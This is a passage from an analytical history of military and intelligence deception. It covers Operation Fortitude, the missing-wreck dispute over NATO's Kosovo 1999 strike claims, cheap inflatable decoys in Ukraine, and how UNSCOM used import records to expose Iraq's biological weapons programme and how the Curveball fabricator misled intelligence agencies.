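Decrypted Abwehr messages showed the Allies what the Abwehr thought, but not what Hitler believed. In late May 1944 Hitler told the Japanese ambassador, Hiroshi Oshima, that he expected diversionary landings elsewhere before the main attack across the Strait of Dover. The Allies decrypted Oshima's report to Tokyo before D-Day. It confirmed that the deception plan matched Hitler's expectations, though he might have held the same view even if the double agents had told the Germans nothing.

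### Deceptions that fit what the victim expects

*Deception Maxims* also used a database of 232 military engagements compiled by Barton Whaley, a historian of deception. Surprise usually followed even when a deception went against the victim's expectations (17 of 21 cases), but it followed more often when the deception fitted them (106 of 110).

The paper warns that its sample was not randomly selected from all military engagements. Failed deceptions may be missing because an enemy who ignored a ruse had little reason to record it. The table shows what would happen if the database contained every success but only one in five failures.

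| Type of deception | Recorded rate of surprise | Rate with the missing failures restored |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted the victim's expectations | 106 of 110 (96%) | 106 of 126 (84%) |
| Did not fit them | 17 of 21 (81%) | 17 of 37 (46%) |

Both rates fall, the second much further, but the odds of surprise are still about six times higher for deceptions that fitted expectations, as in the original figures. The advantage of exploiting expectations is therefore more certain than the high success rates, provided that failures of both kinds were equally likely to be missing from the data. Even then, the exact size of the advantage is uncertain because the smaller group has only 21 cases.

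Fortitude belongs in the first group. German commanders already thought Calais was the natural place to invade, so the planners only had to give them reasons to keep believing it.

### Why contrary evidence may not help

Jones's advice assumes that an observer who receives conflicting evidence will notice the conflict and draw the right conclusion. Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, doubted this, arguing from experimental psychology that analysts tend to explain away evidence that doesn't fit their expectations. He thought this tendency usually makes up for the deceiver's security leaks and any channels the deceiver fails to control.

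His most striking example is a British attempt to make the Germans distrust one double agent so that others would look more trustworthy by comparison. On British instructions, the agent behaved more and more blatantly like a double agent, but the Germans refused to believe that he had changed sides.

Heuer also cites an earlier collection by Whaley of 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968. Every case had imperfect security and some warning, yet the surprise or deception succeeded. This collection has the same weakness as the later one, since cases where a warning worked were less likely to be included.

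Suspicion alone would not solve the problem, because an analyst who expects deception still has to decide which evidence is deceptive. Heuer argues that such an analyst will usually discard whatever conflicts with their existing view. Whaley found ten cases in which one side obtained the other's detailed military plans before an attack. The victims believed all five sets that were fabricated and dismissed as fabrications four of the five that were genuine. They were right in only one case, whereas believing every set or rejecting every set would have made them right in five.

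More evidence may even make matters worse. Heuer reports that additional information generally makes analysts more confident without making them more accurate, because they interpret it in light of what they already believe. He accepts that some new information is revealing enough to improve judgment, but thinks better collection is unlikely to provide enough of it. He also notes that people trust a small amount of consistent evidence more than a larger, less consistent body of it, which gives deceivers a reason to control as many channels as they can, a point on which he and Jones agree.

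They disagree less about channels than it first appears, because they had different observers in mind. Jones's mine follows a rule its designer fixed in advance, so it stays inert unless all the signals, including pressure, arrive. A human analyst can always invent a reason for a missing signal. Multiple channels should therefore protect best when someone decides in advance what would count as a contradiction and what to do about it.

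### Testing both arguments on Fortitude

The German experience before D-Day fits Jones's Lemma well. The Allies controlled the agents and the radio traffic, and German aircraft saw little. HistoryNet reports that no German aircraft, boat, submarine or radar set detected the invasion force on its way to Normandy. The Germans had several channels, but no good one outside Allied control. Their failure therefore provides little evidence about what such a channel would have achieved, and Heuer's theory of explaining away is hardly needed for this period.

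German pilots recognised the fake airfields as fakes, yet the Germans continued to believe the larger story. This seems to give Heuer some support, but their continued belief was also reasonable, because the British had been building decoy airfields since early in the war to draw bombs away from real ones. A false airfield in Kent therefore did not imply a false army. A photograph of empty camps where FUSAG's divisions were supposed to be living would have been much harder to explain.

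After 6 June the Germans were fighting an actual army in Normandy, which gave them plenty of evidence that the Allies did not control in the same way. Yet the landing itself did not contradict the Fortitude story, which included a feint before the attack on Calais. By including the feint, the planners had made the most important contrary evidence much weaker before it arrived. Suppose an analyst initially put the odds at 4 to 1 in favour of a main landing at Calais. If he thought a feint in Normandy was half as likely under the Calais plan as a landing there was under the Normandy plan, the invasion would reduce the odds to 2 to 1. Without the story of a feint, he might have thought a Normandy landing only one-twentieth as likely under the Calais plan, and the odds would have fallen to 1 to 5.

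Evidence against the story should still have accumulated as more Allied divisions came ashore. Heuer describes analysts who compared each day's report with the previous day's and never examined the whole body of evidence. Suppose each week's events were 1.5 times as likely if Normandy was the main attack as if Calais was. An analyst who started at 2 to 1 for Calais and kept a running total would have favoured Normandy after two weeks and given Calais only about a 15% chance by the sixth. One who considered each week alone would have reached 1.3 to 1 for Calais every time, kept his old view and started the next week at 2 to 1 again.

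The six-week delay is consistent with this mistake but does not prove that German commanders made it. If they believed that FUSAG existed, they had a reason to keep troops at Calais even if they thought a landing there was improbable. A 15% chance of a fresh army group attacking a nearly empty coast would have been a serious risk. The false belief about how many divisions the Allies had may therefore have done more damage than the one about where they would land. An analyst who corrected only the destination would still have advised leaving a large force at Calais.

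Heuer's remedies would have led the Germans to that question. He recommends listing several explanations, asking what one would observe if each were true, and looking for expected evidence that is missing. For FUSAG, the alternatives were a full army group in Kent, a much smaller force and no force at all. Aerial photographs could have distinguished them, and so might interrogations of soldiers captured in Normandy, who had spent months in England and could have described crowded or empty roads and camps. Many of these prisoners would have known only their own area, and some had probably heard the cover story, but the Allies could not write their answers in advance as they wrote Garbo's reports.

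## Kosovo 1999 and later decoys: air assessments against ground counts

In 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to stop Serbian forces from driving Albanians out of Kosovo, and its pilots spent part of that time hunting tanks and guns. Afterward, NATO investigators could compare the reports from aircraft with the wreckage on the ground, a check German officers never had on Patton's supposed divisions in Kent. The Pentagon estimated that the bombing had destroyed about 120 tanks and self-propelled guns, but the investigators found the wrecks of 26.

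### What NATO could see from the air

According to RAND's *Operation Allied Force*, Serbian anti-aircraft guns and shoulder-fired missiles kept NATO's bombers at 15,000 feet or higher, where crews sometimes had trouble identifying what they saw. From directly above at that height, a seven-metre tank looks as large as a 1.5-millimetre speck seen from a metre away. Targeting cameras magnify the image but don't show whether a dark shape under a net is made of steel.

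NATO also had satellites, U-2 spy planes and an unprecedented number of drones, some of which could keep watching one area. But Cohen and Shelton (2000), the US defence secretary and the country's most senior officer, reported to Congress that clouds covered more than half the sky over 70% of the time, and that only 24 of the 78 days allowed unimpeded strikes. When reconnaissance reached a site two or three days after an attack, analysts found it extremely difficult to tell which aircraft had caused the damage.

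Pilots, cockpit cameras, drones and satellites all view an object from above and at a distance, and most view it only briefly, so whatever looks like a tank in one view will probably look like a tank in the rest. This is true even though a fault in one instrument doesn't affect the others. Intercepted radio messages and witnesses on the ground don't have this weakness. NATO used both, but it had no troops of its own in Kosovo to inspect suspicious vehicles up close.

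### Hidden tanks and false ones

Serbian forces emptied most of their barracks before the war began. They put men and equipment in woods, tunnels, barns, schools and monasteries, and moved mainly at night or in bad weather, in small convoys or among civilian traffic. Cohen and Shelton's report includes photographs of a decoy artillery piece and a decoy missile launcher. The Independent described false tanks made of black logs on old lorry wheels, and a bridge made of polyethylene sheeting that NATO "destroyed" many times, 300 metres from the real bridge it protected.

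Decoys are more useful when the real tanks are hidden. Suppose an area contains 100 hidden tanks and 20 decoys standing in the open, and pilots can spot 10% of the tanks and 90% of the decoys. They will see 10 real tanks and 18 decoys, so decoys make up almost two-thirds of what they see, though only a sixth of what is there. Making a log tank that gets noticed is also much easier than making a painted box that goes unnoticed, as the camouflage experiments required.

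### From pilots' claims to confirmed strikes

A Pentagon slide of 10 June 1999 gave figures of about 120 tanks and self-propelled guns, 220 armoured personnel carriers, and 450 artillery pieces and mortars. *Disjointed War* (2002), a RAND study by Nardulli, Perry and colleagues, notes that the slide did not specify whether these had been destroyed, damaged or merely attacked. But when Defense Secretary William Cohen presented it, he said NATO had destroyed more than half the artillery and more than a third of the armoured vehicles.

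General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander in Europe, then ordered a review of all the missions over Kosovo. Crews had reported hitting a mobile target in 1,955 of them. The reviewers counted a strike as successful only if a second source supported the crew's report. These sources included cockpit video, forward air controllers, photographs from before and after the strike, informants and site inspections. Rebecca Grant, who had consulted for the Air Force on the campaign, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000) that fifteen kinds of second source were acceptable. *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (2000), in the same magazine, reports that 55% of the confirmed strikes had one extra source and 45% had two or more.

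Clark presented the results in September. Castle (1999), in *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence*, gives the outcome for the 181 claimed strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns:

| Outcome of the review | Strikes |
|---|---|
| Confirmed, with a wreck at the site | 26 |
| Confirmed from other evidence, with no wreck | 67 |
| Repeat report of a hit already counted | 19 |
| Decoy | 9 |
| Not confirmed | 60 |

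The method was strict in some ways. According to Grant, reviewers counted a claim as a repeat if it was within two nautical miles of another vehicle strike, which probably removed some separate hits. Some of the 60 unconfirmed claims may also have been real hits.

But a second source helps only with errors it doesn't share with the first. Cockpit video can show that a crew misremembered an attack or that the bomb fell in a field. If the bomb landed on a log tank, the video supports the crew's report, because it shows the same object from the same aircraft at the same moment. The 55% and 45% figures don't show how many of the extra sources were independent of the aircraft. A forward air controller overhead would have been only slightly more independent than the video, and an informant standing beside the vehicle much more.

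The nine decoys are only those the reviewers recognised, so the true number could be higher. The Independent reported that the log tanks took many more hits than the real ones, which is hard to reconcile with nine decoys against 93 confirmed strikes. Across all types of target, the review identified only 25 strikes on decoys.

### Hits, kills and wrecks

In NATO's review, a "successful strike" meant that an aircraft had delivered its weapon on what appeared to be a valid target. Cohen and Shelton say that the assessment contains no data on how badly the targets were damaged. A British minister gave Parliament a slightly stronger definition, saying that "successfully struck" meant destroyed or damaged (Hansard, 2000).

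A bomb that lands twenty metres from a tank may break a track, which the crew can repair by the next morning. Another may wreck the engine, leaving the tank useless for months but still worth towing away. Soldiers call either one a kill if it takes the tank out of the fight. A *catastrophic kill* leaves the tank not worth repairing, and only this kind reliably leaves a wreck for investigators to find. The number of wrecks is therefore a minimum for the number of vehicles destroyed. The number of strikes can be far higher than either, even if everyone reports honestly.

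The team of about 30 to 35 people that searched for wrecks began work in early July. It visited 429 places and found very little destroyed equipment. *Newsweek* obtained a draft of the team's findings and published them in May 2000 as evidence of a cover-up.

| Source of the count | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
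| Serbian army, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |
| NATO's confirmed strikes, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Wrecks, according to Hansard | 26 | 12 | not given |
| *Newsweek*, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

*Newsweek*'s figure of 14 includes only tanks. The team also found 12 self-propelled guns, which look like tanks from the air. Counting them brings the total to 26 wrecks, still 67 fewer than the 93 confirmed strikes.

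The Serbian figures came from General Nebojsa Pavkovic, who also claimed to have shot down 47 NATO aircraft when NATO had lost two. The Independent's *Liberation Of Kosovo*, a June 1999 report from the province, gives his tank losses as seven rather than 13, so his own count was inconsistent. Still, the figure of 13 differed from the survey's by one.

### The dispute over the missing wrecks

The Irish Times' *Report claims NATO lost war in Kosovo* quotes *Newsweek*'s conclusion that the bombing "barely dented Serb artillery and armour". The Air Force's defenders replied that *Newsweek* had mistaken one part of the evidence for the whole. The survey team was studying how well particular bombs and fuses had worked, and its deputy leader, Michael Duvall, told Air & Space Forces Magazine, "Our job was not to account for successful strikes." The newest sites the team visited were about four weeks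 old, and some were three months old.

According to this defence, the Serbs had removed everything worth saving. Their withdrawal lasted from 10 to 20 June, after the bombing had stopped. Grant writes that they used about a hundred heavy transporters to take tanks out. Crews had also reported during the war that vehicles they had hit one day were gone the next.

Nardulli and colleagues doubt that the Serbs removed wrecked vehicles. They believe the Serbs had few heavy transporters, and see little reason for them to risk air attack to recover vehicles that were beyond repair. This objection is sound for the weeks of bombing but weaker for the ten days of withdrawal. Castle reported that NATO's September briefing cited tracks where the Serbs had dragged tanks away, but Nardulli and colleagues say the survey team found no drag marks.

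Mount Pastrik, near the Albanian border, is a better test. Towards the end of the war, B-52s bombed Serbian forces fighting a large battle there against Albanian guerrillas. When a reporter asked Clark about the result, he referred the question to a pilot, who said that quite a few vehicles had been destroyed. The team searched the area extensively and found neither destroyed equipment nor fragments of any. Soldiers in a hurry can haul away a burnt-out tank, but they seldom pick up every scrap of metal around it. The simplest explanation is that the bombs destroyed few or no vehicles there.

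NATO could easily have learned more by counting the Serbian vehicles as they left Kosovo, but nobody did. There were few roads out, and the withdrawal took place in daylight in front of reporters. A count would have shown how many tanks drove out, how many left on transporters and how many of those were damaged. It would have required no secret sources, and the Serbs would have found it hard to fake because decoy tanks made of logs can't drive.

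Under a 1996 arms control agreement, Yugoslavia declared its heavy weapons every year, which provides a documentary check. It listed 1,025 tanks at the start of 1999 and 1,016 a year later. Nardulli and colleagues warn that the declarations may have been false and that armies gain and lose vehicles for reasons other than combat. The declared losses do look too low. The survey team had found 14 wrecked tanks, but the declared total fell by only nine. The one type of self-propelled gun on the list fell by a single vehicle, although the team had found 12 wrecked self-propelled guns. Yugoslavia may have brought stored vehicles back into service, or some of the wrecks may have been models outside the agreement, so the declarations can't settle the dispute between the two sides.

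Clark estimated that there were 350 tanks and 450 armoured personnel carriers in Kosovo. NATO's confirmed strikes come to about 31% of that total, and the wrecks listed in Hansard to less than 5%. Cohen's claim that NATO had destroyed more than a third of the armoured vehicles was therefore wrong even by NATO's later figures, which included damaged vehicles. *Newsweek*'s count of destroyed vehicles was more accurate, but it left out those that were damaged and recovered. Nardulli and colleagues judge that the damage was relatively modest, noting that the departing units had high morale and plenty of intact equipment.

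Some of the Air Force's supporters argued that the number of tanks hardly mattered, since Yugoslavia had accepted NATO's terms. Barry, one of the *Newsweek* reporters, debated this with Aubin in letters to the magazine that had published Aubin's article. Barry replied that if air power is poor at finding scattered vehicles in difficult terrain, the Air Force should either improve or avoid such battles. Cohen and Shelton add that tanks hidden in barns can't manoeuvre, so the bombing weakened the army even when it missed. That is true, but light infantry and police could still drive people from their homes, and air attacks did little to hinder the large-scale expulsions Serbian forces carried out in April.

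### Inflatable weapons in Ukraine

Drones now watch the front in Ukraine far more persistently than aircraft watched Kosovo, which has made decoys more important. El Español's *Cazas de combate y tanques hinchables "low cost"* (2026) reports on a Telegraph investigation that found Chinese firms selling inflatable copies of Russian fighters, tanks, missile launchers and air defence systems. Some of the inflatable aircraft cost only a few hundred dollars. Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment said that false targets matter more because large equipment has become hard to hide. Ukraine uses copies made of wood and other cheap materials.

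Gauss, one of the Chinese makers, advertises models that imitate the heat and radio emissions of the originals and claims they can mislead radar. Interia's *Wielkie zakupy u sojusznika, Rosja zaopatruje się na potęgę. Nowe ustalenia* reports that the company also says they have been tested in combat. In one advertisement, a woman called Shina says a customer ordered 500 inflatable tanks and later asked for heating pads and metallic paint. The evidence that these additions fool military sensors comes from the company's own marketing.

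There is better evidence that Russia uses the decoys at all. TechRadar's *From inflatable Chinese jets to fake F-16s* mentions earlier documentation of Chinese-made replicas in Russian service. The often repeated figure of about $120 million in Russian imports is much weaker evidence, because the customs category also covers camping and sports equipment.

Portal Obronny's *Chińskie dmuchane atrapy na froncie na Ukrainie* compares a decoy costing a few hundred dollars with missiles costing tens or hundreds of thousands. At $500 per decoy and $100,000 per missile, one missile costs as much as 200 decoys. The comparison leaves out the value of a real target. If a real launcher is worth $3 million, firing a $100,000 missile at a suspected one makes financial sense whenever the chance that it is real exceeds one in thirty.

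The greater harm to the attacker comes from running short of missiles. Suppose there are 10 real launchers among 40 decoys, and the attacker has 20 missiles that never miss. If all 50 objects look alike, the attacker will destroy four real launchers on average. If a thermal camera exposes 30 of the decoys because they are cold, 20 objects remain, and the attacker can destroy all 10 launchers. Heating those 30 decoys at $200 each would cost the defender $6,000 and save six launchers. The attacker could also spend longer checking each object, but this ties up drones and analysts. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, says this burden is part of the purpose of decoys.

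### What each extra sensor adds to the price

A decoy becomes harder to make when the enemy adds sensors, as Jones's Lemma suggests. How much harder depends on whether the new sensor detects a by-product of the real object or the work that object does.

A decoy can imitate the heat of a parked tank without an engine, because that heat is only a by-product. A T-72's engine produces about 580 kilowatts, but the decoy needs only a warm patch where the engine would be. Keeping two square metres of fabric 20 degrees warmer than the air takes roughly half a kilowatt, about as much as a small electric heater. To match a tank in a detailed thermal image, the decoy would also need warm exhausts and wheels, in the right places and cooling at the right rate.

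Radar echoes are also cheap to produce. Three metal triangles joined at right angles, like the inside corner of a box, send a radar signal straight back towards its source. Engineers describe the strength of an echo by its *radar cross-section*. For such a corner it is at most

4πa⁴ / (3λ²),

where a is the length of the inner edges and λ is the radar's wavelength. With edges of 30 centimetres and a wavelength of 3 centimetres, it comes to about 38 square metres, from plates with a total area of only 0.14 square metres. On a simple radar, this can pass for a large vehicle. A radar that forms detailed pictures would show one bright point where a tank has many, so the maker would need several smaller reflectors in a plausible pattern. That adds some design work and a little metal.

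A closed shelter can make a decoy even cheaper. El Español reports that the Chinese catalogue includes hangars and camouflage tents that give off heat as if they held equipment. Because observers know that armies keep aircraft in hangars, a warm hangar may convince them without a fake aircraft inside.

Decoys cost more when they have to fool a sensor that detects movement. A decoy that drives across a field needs an engine and wheels, but it doesn't need a gun, armour or a trained crew, so an old lorry may be enough. *Russia Purchased $120 Million Worth of Inflatable Military Equipment Models from China*, an article from the Ukrainian outlet UA.News, which is not neutral in the war, reports that Russian troops have put dummy machine-gunners on old vehicles to imitate the mobile teams that shoot at drones.

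An airborne decoy has to reproduce even more of what the real object does. A false attack drone must fly towards the target at a believable speed and height, so it needs wings, a motor and some means of navigation, but not a warhead or accurate guidance. Dagens' *Russia faces a new challenge as Ukraine reveals clever strategy* reports a Ukrainian commander's claim that his forces have sent hundreds of decoys, some empty and some carrying explosives, and that newer jet-powered ones look like missiles on radar. Nobody outside the Ukrainian military has verified this. Mixing empty and armed drones would make sense, however, because a defender who can't tell which are empty has to shoot at all of them.

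Adding a sensor brings the price of a convincing decoy closer to that of the real object only to the extent that the sensor measures the object's function. If a decoy had to destroy a target to be convincing, it would have to be a real weapon. Heat and radar sensors measure almost nothing about a parked tank's ability to do this, so a decoy can fool both and still cost a tiny fraction of what the tank does.

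### Tracks, supplies and waiting

Tanks weigh 40 tonnes or more and leave ruts in soft ground, whereas two soldiers can carry a deflated decoy into a field. A decoy surrounded by unmarked grass is therefore suspicious. The deceiver can first drive a real tank or a heavy tractor to the spot, and one vehicle can leave tracks at dozens of sites in a night, so each decoy still takes little work. Rain and new grass gradually erase the tracks, so someone has to renew them.

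Supplies are harder to fake for long. A working tank company receives fuel, food, spare parts and visits from mechanics. Imitating this takes a driver and fuel for every daily lorry trip, and a larger deception needs more lorries. Heating a decoy at half a kilowatt for a whole day takes 12 kilowatt-hours, or about four litres of fuel in a small generator, which someone has to deliver. Inflatables also need air. UA.News reports that rubber tanks near Zaporizhzhia have been deflating, which a second drone flight later in the day would reveal.

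Waiting can expose a decoy because decoys never do anything. Suppose a real tank has a 70% chance of staying in place on any night, while a decoy always stays. The chance that a real tank would stay for seven nights is 0.7⁷, or about 8%. An observer who started with even odds and saw the object stay all seven nights should put the chance that it is real at just under 8%.

This works only if real tanks have a reason to move. In Kosovo, Serbian crews could leave their tanks under trees for days because no NATO army was coming over the border. If a hidden tank has a 95% chance of staying put each night, it has a 70% chance of still being there after a week, and the same observer would still give it a 41% chance of being real. Watching for longer would help only slowly, and clouds also hindered observation.

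A ground attack would have shortened the wait, because defenders have to bring up tanks, fire guns and deliver ammunition, and decoys made of logs can't do any of this. Nardulli and colleagues blame the poor results against Serbian vehicles partly on the lack of a serious ground threat, which left Serbian forces free to disperse and hide. The battle at Mount Pastrik came closest to testing this argument. The admiral commanding the American task force thought that air strikes became effective against armour only once the guerrillas attacked, but the search found no wrecks there. The guerrillas were lightly armed, and Serbian counterattacks drove them back nearly to where they had started, so they may never have forced many tanks into the open.

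## Iraq's weapons programmes: inspections and intelligence reports

Iraq hid its main biological weapons plant, Al Hakam, behind a working factory for animal feed and pesticide. This made it much harder to expose than a decoy tank, which an observer can sometimes identify by waiting, because it never does anything. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles, and a special commission, UNSCOM, sent inspectors to check. The inspectors walked through Al Hakam, sampled its equipment and installed cameras, but some of the strongest evidence came from outside the plant, in records of how much food for bacteria Iraq had bought abroad.

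By 2002, American intelligence agencies believed that Iraq was making biological weapons again, this time in mobile laboratories. They had many reports of these laboratories, but almost all came from one man, who had made the story up.

### A factory that made real feed

UNSCOM's *Note by the Secretary-General* (October 1995) gives the account Iraq eventually provided. In 1990, Al Hakam produced about 6,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,425 litres of anthrax. After the war, Iraq destroyed its biological weapons with no inspectors present. In May 1991 it described Al Hakam as a site for the future production of vaccines or single-cell protein, an animal feed made from microbes such as yeast.

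Iraq then staged the whole plant to fit this story, making much of the story true. According to UNMOVIC's *The Biological Weapons Programme*, a history by the commission that replaced UNSCOM, the plant made about 20 tonnes of feed from brewery waste between 1992 and 1994. From 1993 it also made 40 to 50 tonnes of pesticide a year and packed it in labelled bags. Colleges tested the feed on chickens and fish.

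By March 1995 UNSCOM had 16 cameras at Al Hakam, and its inspectors visited more than 20 times over the next six months. Cameras installed in 1994 could not show what had happened there in 1990. Inspectors also sampled a dryer and found no trace of the biological weapons they tested for.

The site did contain clues. The first inspectors, in autumn 1991, already suspected that Iraq had planned the plant as the next stage of a weapons programme. Its three areas were spread over three by six kilometres, which made little sense for a feed factory. The animal building had expensive filters for both incoming and outgoing air, which Iraq said prevented the spread of animal diseases. When inspectors asked for the ventilation plan of another building, Iraq said that page had been lost.

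The business plan was also odd. Iraq said it needed 200,000 to 250,000 tonnes of single-cell protein a year, but the largest fermenter it was planning would have made about 500 tonnes, roughly 0.2% of that. The pesticide was so fine that it rose in a cloud when farmers applied it. In 1995 UNSCOM found that the bacteria in it lacked the genes needed to kill insects. UNMOVIC notes that Iraqi scientists may not have known this, so the useless pesticide could have been a mistake.

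According to The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*, Nasir Hindawi, a former head of the biological weapons programme, told CNN in 2003 that he had been ordered to call the plant peaceful but that "the inspectors were not fooled". But a badly planned civilian factory might have shown some of the same oddities, and Iraq controlled the building plans, the production figures and the staff whom inspectors interviewed. To settle its suspicions, UNSCOM needed evidence that Iraq had not been able to stage.

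### What cameras and unannounced visits could catch

The cameras were better at detecting current violations. In April 1995 UNSCOM told Iraq to stop using machines it had bought to make engines for banned missiles. The cameras showed that the machines were still running, and by the end of July Iraq had destroyed the equipment. That summer, chemical inspectors found that Iraq had moved and used four pieces of equipment carrying UNSCOM's identification tags.

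Inspectors based in Baghdad visited many sites without notice, which gave Iraq less time to move equipment, rehearse answers or clean up. Iraq had already moved equipment at biological sites between visits without declaring it, so successive teams recorded conflicting inventories.

Letting inspectors choose what to examine has a similar advantage. Three times a year Iraq had to present 10% of its permitted missiles, and UNSCOM chose which missiles and when. Suppose Iraq had 100 missiles and had secretly extended the range of five. Iraq could always leave out those five if it chose which ten to present, but inspectors choosing ten at random would have a 42% chance of finding at least one of them, and an 80% chance over three such checks. The tags made it harder for Iraq to substitute an unaltered missile for the one requested.

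None of this helps if inspectors don't know a site exists, or if the illegal work has already stopped, so UNSCOM also had to find out what Iraq had done before the cameras arrived.

### Thirty-nine tonnes of growth medium

Bacteria need nutrients, which laboratories supply as a powder called growth medium. *New Era Threat* reports that UNSCOM discovered in late 1994 that an Iraqi military purchasing office had imported 39 tonnes of this powder. Iraq said the purchase was for hospitals, which use growth medium to identify infections.

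UNSCOM tested this claim with a *material balance*, which compares the amount a country acquired with the amounts it used, lost and still has:

acquired = used + lost + remaining.

UNSCOM (1995) set out the main figures in an April report.

| Growth medium | Amount |
|---|---|
| Imported by the purchasing office in 1988 | nearly 39,000 kg |
| Found in storage | about 22,000 kg |
| Unaccounted for | about 17,000 kg |
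| Declared hospital use of all such media | under 200 kg a year |

At 200 kilograms a year, the import would have lasted about 195 years, but the manufacturer guaranteed it for only four or five. The hospitals would have used no more than 1,000 kilograms in five years. To use up the missing 17 tonnes in that time, they would have had to use 3,400 kilograms a year, 17 times the declared maximum.

Iraq supplied the figure for hospital use, and UNSCOM called its declarations imprecise and changing. However, the conclusion didn't depend on an exact figure. Even if hospitals had used ten times as much as Iraq declared, they would have used 10 tonnes in five years, leaving 7 of the 17 missing tonnes unexplained.

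The packaging didn't fit hospital use either. Because the powder spoils quickly once opened, hospitals normally receive it in packs of 0.1 to 1 kilogram, but these imports came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. The imports included only a few of the types hospitals need, and not the most common ones. The imported types were suitable for growing anthrax and the bacteria that produce botulinum toxin.

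Iraq called the purchase a one-off mistake, but UNSCOM had evidence that it bought more large packages in 1989 and 1990. Meanwhile, the health ministry kept buying small packs. In one case, it bought a few kilograms of two types only months after the military office had bought 2¼ tonnes of the same types.

Iraq said the missing powder had gone to regional hospitals, where rioters destroyed it and the records after the war. It said none had gone to regions without riots, such as the area around Baghdad. Nobody had sent the damaged hospitals replacements, although tonnes of the powder were still in storage. Iraq produced documents to prove the deliveries, then admitted it had "recreated" them.

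These import records were a cross-modal check on the factory visits. Iraq could forge a delivery note from its own health ministry, but changing foreign suppliers' records would have been much harder. Iraq had also made the purchase three years before the inspections began, so it had not arranged the order to satisfy inspectors. A potential supplier also confirmed that Iraq had tried to order anthrax strains suited to weapons, which Iraq denied. In June, UNSCOM's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) said that foreign governments had sent further documents supporting its conclusions.

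The balance showed that Iraq had bought far more growth medium than its hospitals could use and could not account for much of it. It did not show whether Iraq had grown anthrax, how much it had made or whether it had put any in bombs. UNSCOM therefore reported a "high risk" that Iraq had used the material to make biological weapons, but did not claim proof.

### The admissions of 1995

Iraq changed its account in stages.

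| Date in 1995 | Iraq's account |
|---|---|
| March | a small defensive research programme with ten staff |
| 1 July | an offensive programme that made two agents at Al Hakam but never put them in weapons |
| 4 August | the same claims in a formal written declaration |
| 17 August | 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads filled, with more agents and more sites |

On 7 August, between the last two statements, General Hussein Kamel left Baghdad. He had run Iraq's weapons programmes for long periods, and Jordan gave him asylum. The first admission came five weeks before his defection, so his defection did not cause it.

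The material balance probably made complete denial hard to sustain, but Iraq also had a political reason to talk. Its deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, had told UNSCOM that Iraq would address the biological question in late June if the prospects for lifting sanctions looked good. Iraq made its admission in July, after UNSCOM issued a report that Iraq considered positive enough.

The defection seems to have led Iraq to reveal much of what it was still hiding. On 17 August Iraq withdrew the declaration it had submitted less than two weeks earlier and admitted filling weapons. It blamed Kamel for the concealment and said he had deceived other leaders too. Three days later an Iraqi general suggested that UNSCOM's chairman visit a farm that he said had belonged to Kamel. The chairman's team found boxes in a locked chicken house there, containing more than half a million pages of documents, mostly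 about the nuclear programme.

Iraq had led the inspectors to these papers, so it may have chosen what they found. The papers were still valuable because they contradicted Iraq's claim that it had destroyed all such records, and they helped expose false statements about other weapons. But they did not include the relevant archives of the defence ministry or the headquarters of the military industries. UNSCOM concluded that Iraq was probably withholding more documents.

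### Making the figures balance

Once Iraq knew that UNSCOM was counting growth medium, it could adjust its account to fit the total. In July 1995 inspectors strongly suspected that Iraq had altered its figures for weapons production and medium use to explain the missing medium. Britain's Iraq Inquiry cites a later UNSCOM team's view that Iraqi officials "tended to change production data to accommodate newly discovered facts".

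A country under inspection can easily make a material balance add up if it supplies several of the figures. Suppose inspectors know only that 17 tonnes are missing. Iraq could say that it used all 17 to grow bacteria, or that it used 8 and the other 9 spoiled. Both accounts add up, but the second implies far less anthrax. To tell them apart, inspectors would need other evidence, such as fermenter logs or the remains of the weapons.

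Iraq similarly overstated how many missiles it had destroyed. It said it destroyed 89 in 1991, but UNSCOM later established that the number was 83. The false claim about the other six helped Iraq conceal undeclared tests and its efforts to build its own missiles. Because Iraq had destroyed the missiles without witnesses, inspectors could not look up the correct figure in their own records.

Even after Iraq's admissions, UNSCOM (1999) said it could not present a material balance for the biological programme because it had no firm basis for either side of the calculation. The growth medium had shown that Iraq's denial was false, but UNSCOM still could not establish how much Iraq had made or whether it had destroyed everything.

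### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, and no inspectors replaced them for nearly four years. During that time, an Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany, code-named Curveball, described a mobile biological weapons programme. German intelligence officers interviewed him extensively between January 2000 and September 2001, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation cited in Leading to War's *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?*. He claimed to have worked on biological weapons vehicles from 1995 and named six sites where Iraq might be hiding them.

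German intelligence passed his account to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which circulated almost 100 reports based on it. CIA analysts then used these reports in their assessments. A mobile programme would have explained why inspectors might find nothing at fixed sites, and the idea fitted what analysts already believed about Iraq.

In October 2002, the agencies told American policymakers in a joint estimate that Iraq had biological weapons. Earlier assessments had said only that it could have them. Former CIA officer Tyler Drumheller and his co-author Monaghan quote the official inquiry's finding that the supposed mobile laboratories were instrumental in this change.

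That inquiry, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, reported in 2005. By then, investigators had searched Iraq and found no mobile weapons laboratories or stocks of biological weapons. The Silberman-Robb Commission's *Case Study* calls Curveball a fabricator and says that nearly all the agencies' information on the mobile laboratories came from him.

The commission found failures at each stage. The DIA's human intelligence service had not tried to find out whether Curveball was reliable. CIA analysts gave his story too much weight because it matched their expectations. Senior intelligence officials learned of serious doubts about him before the war but did not pass them on to Colin Powell, the secretary of state, who was trying to remove questionable claims from his speech to the UN Security Council.

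Powell told the Council in February 2003 that four people had described the laboratories. Curveball was one of them. Intelligence officials had identified another as a fabricator almost a year earlier, but the DIA had never withdrawn his report, so analysts continued to use it, and it appeared in the October 2002 estimate. A third, also an asylum seeker, withdrew his account after the war.

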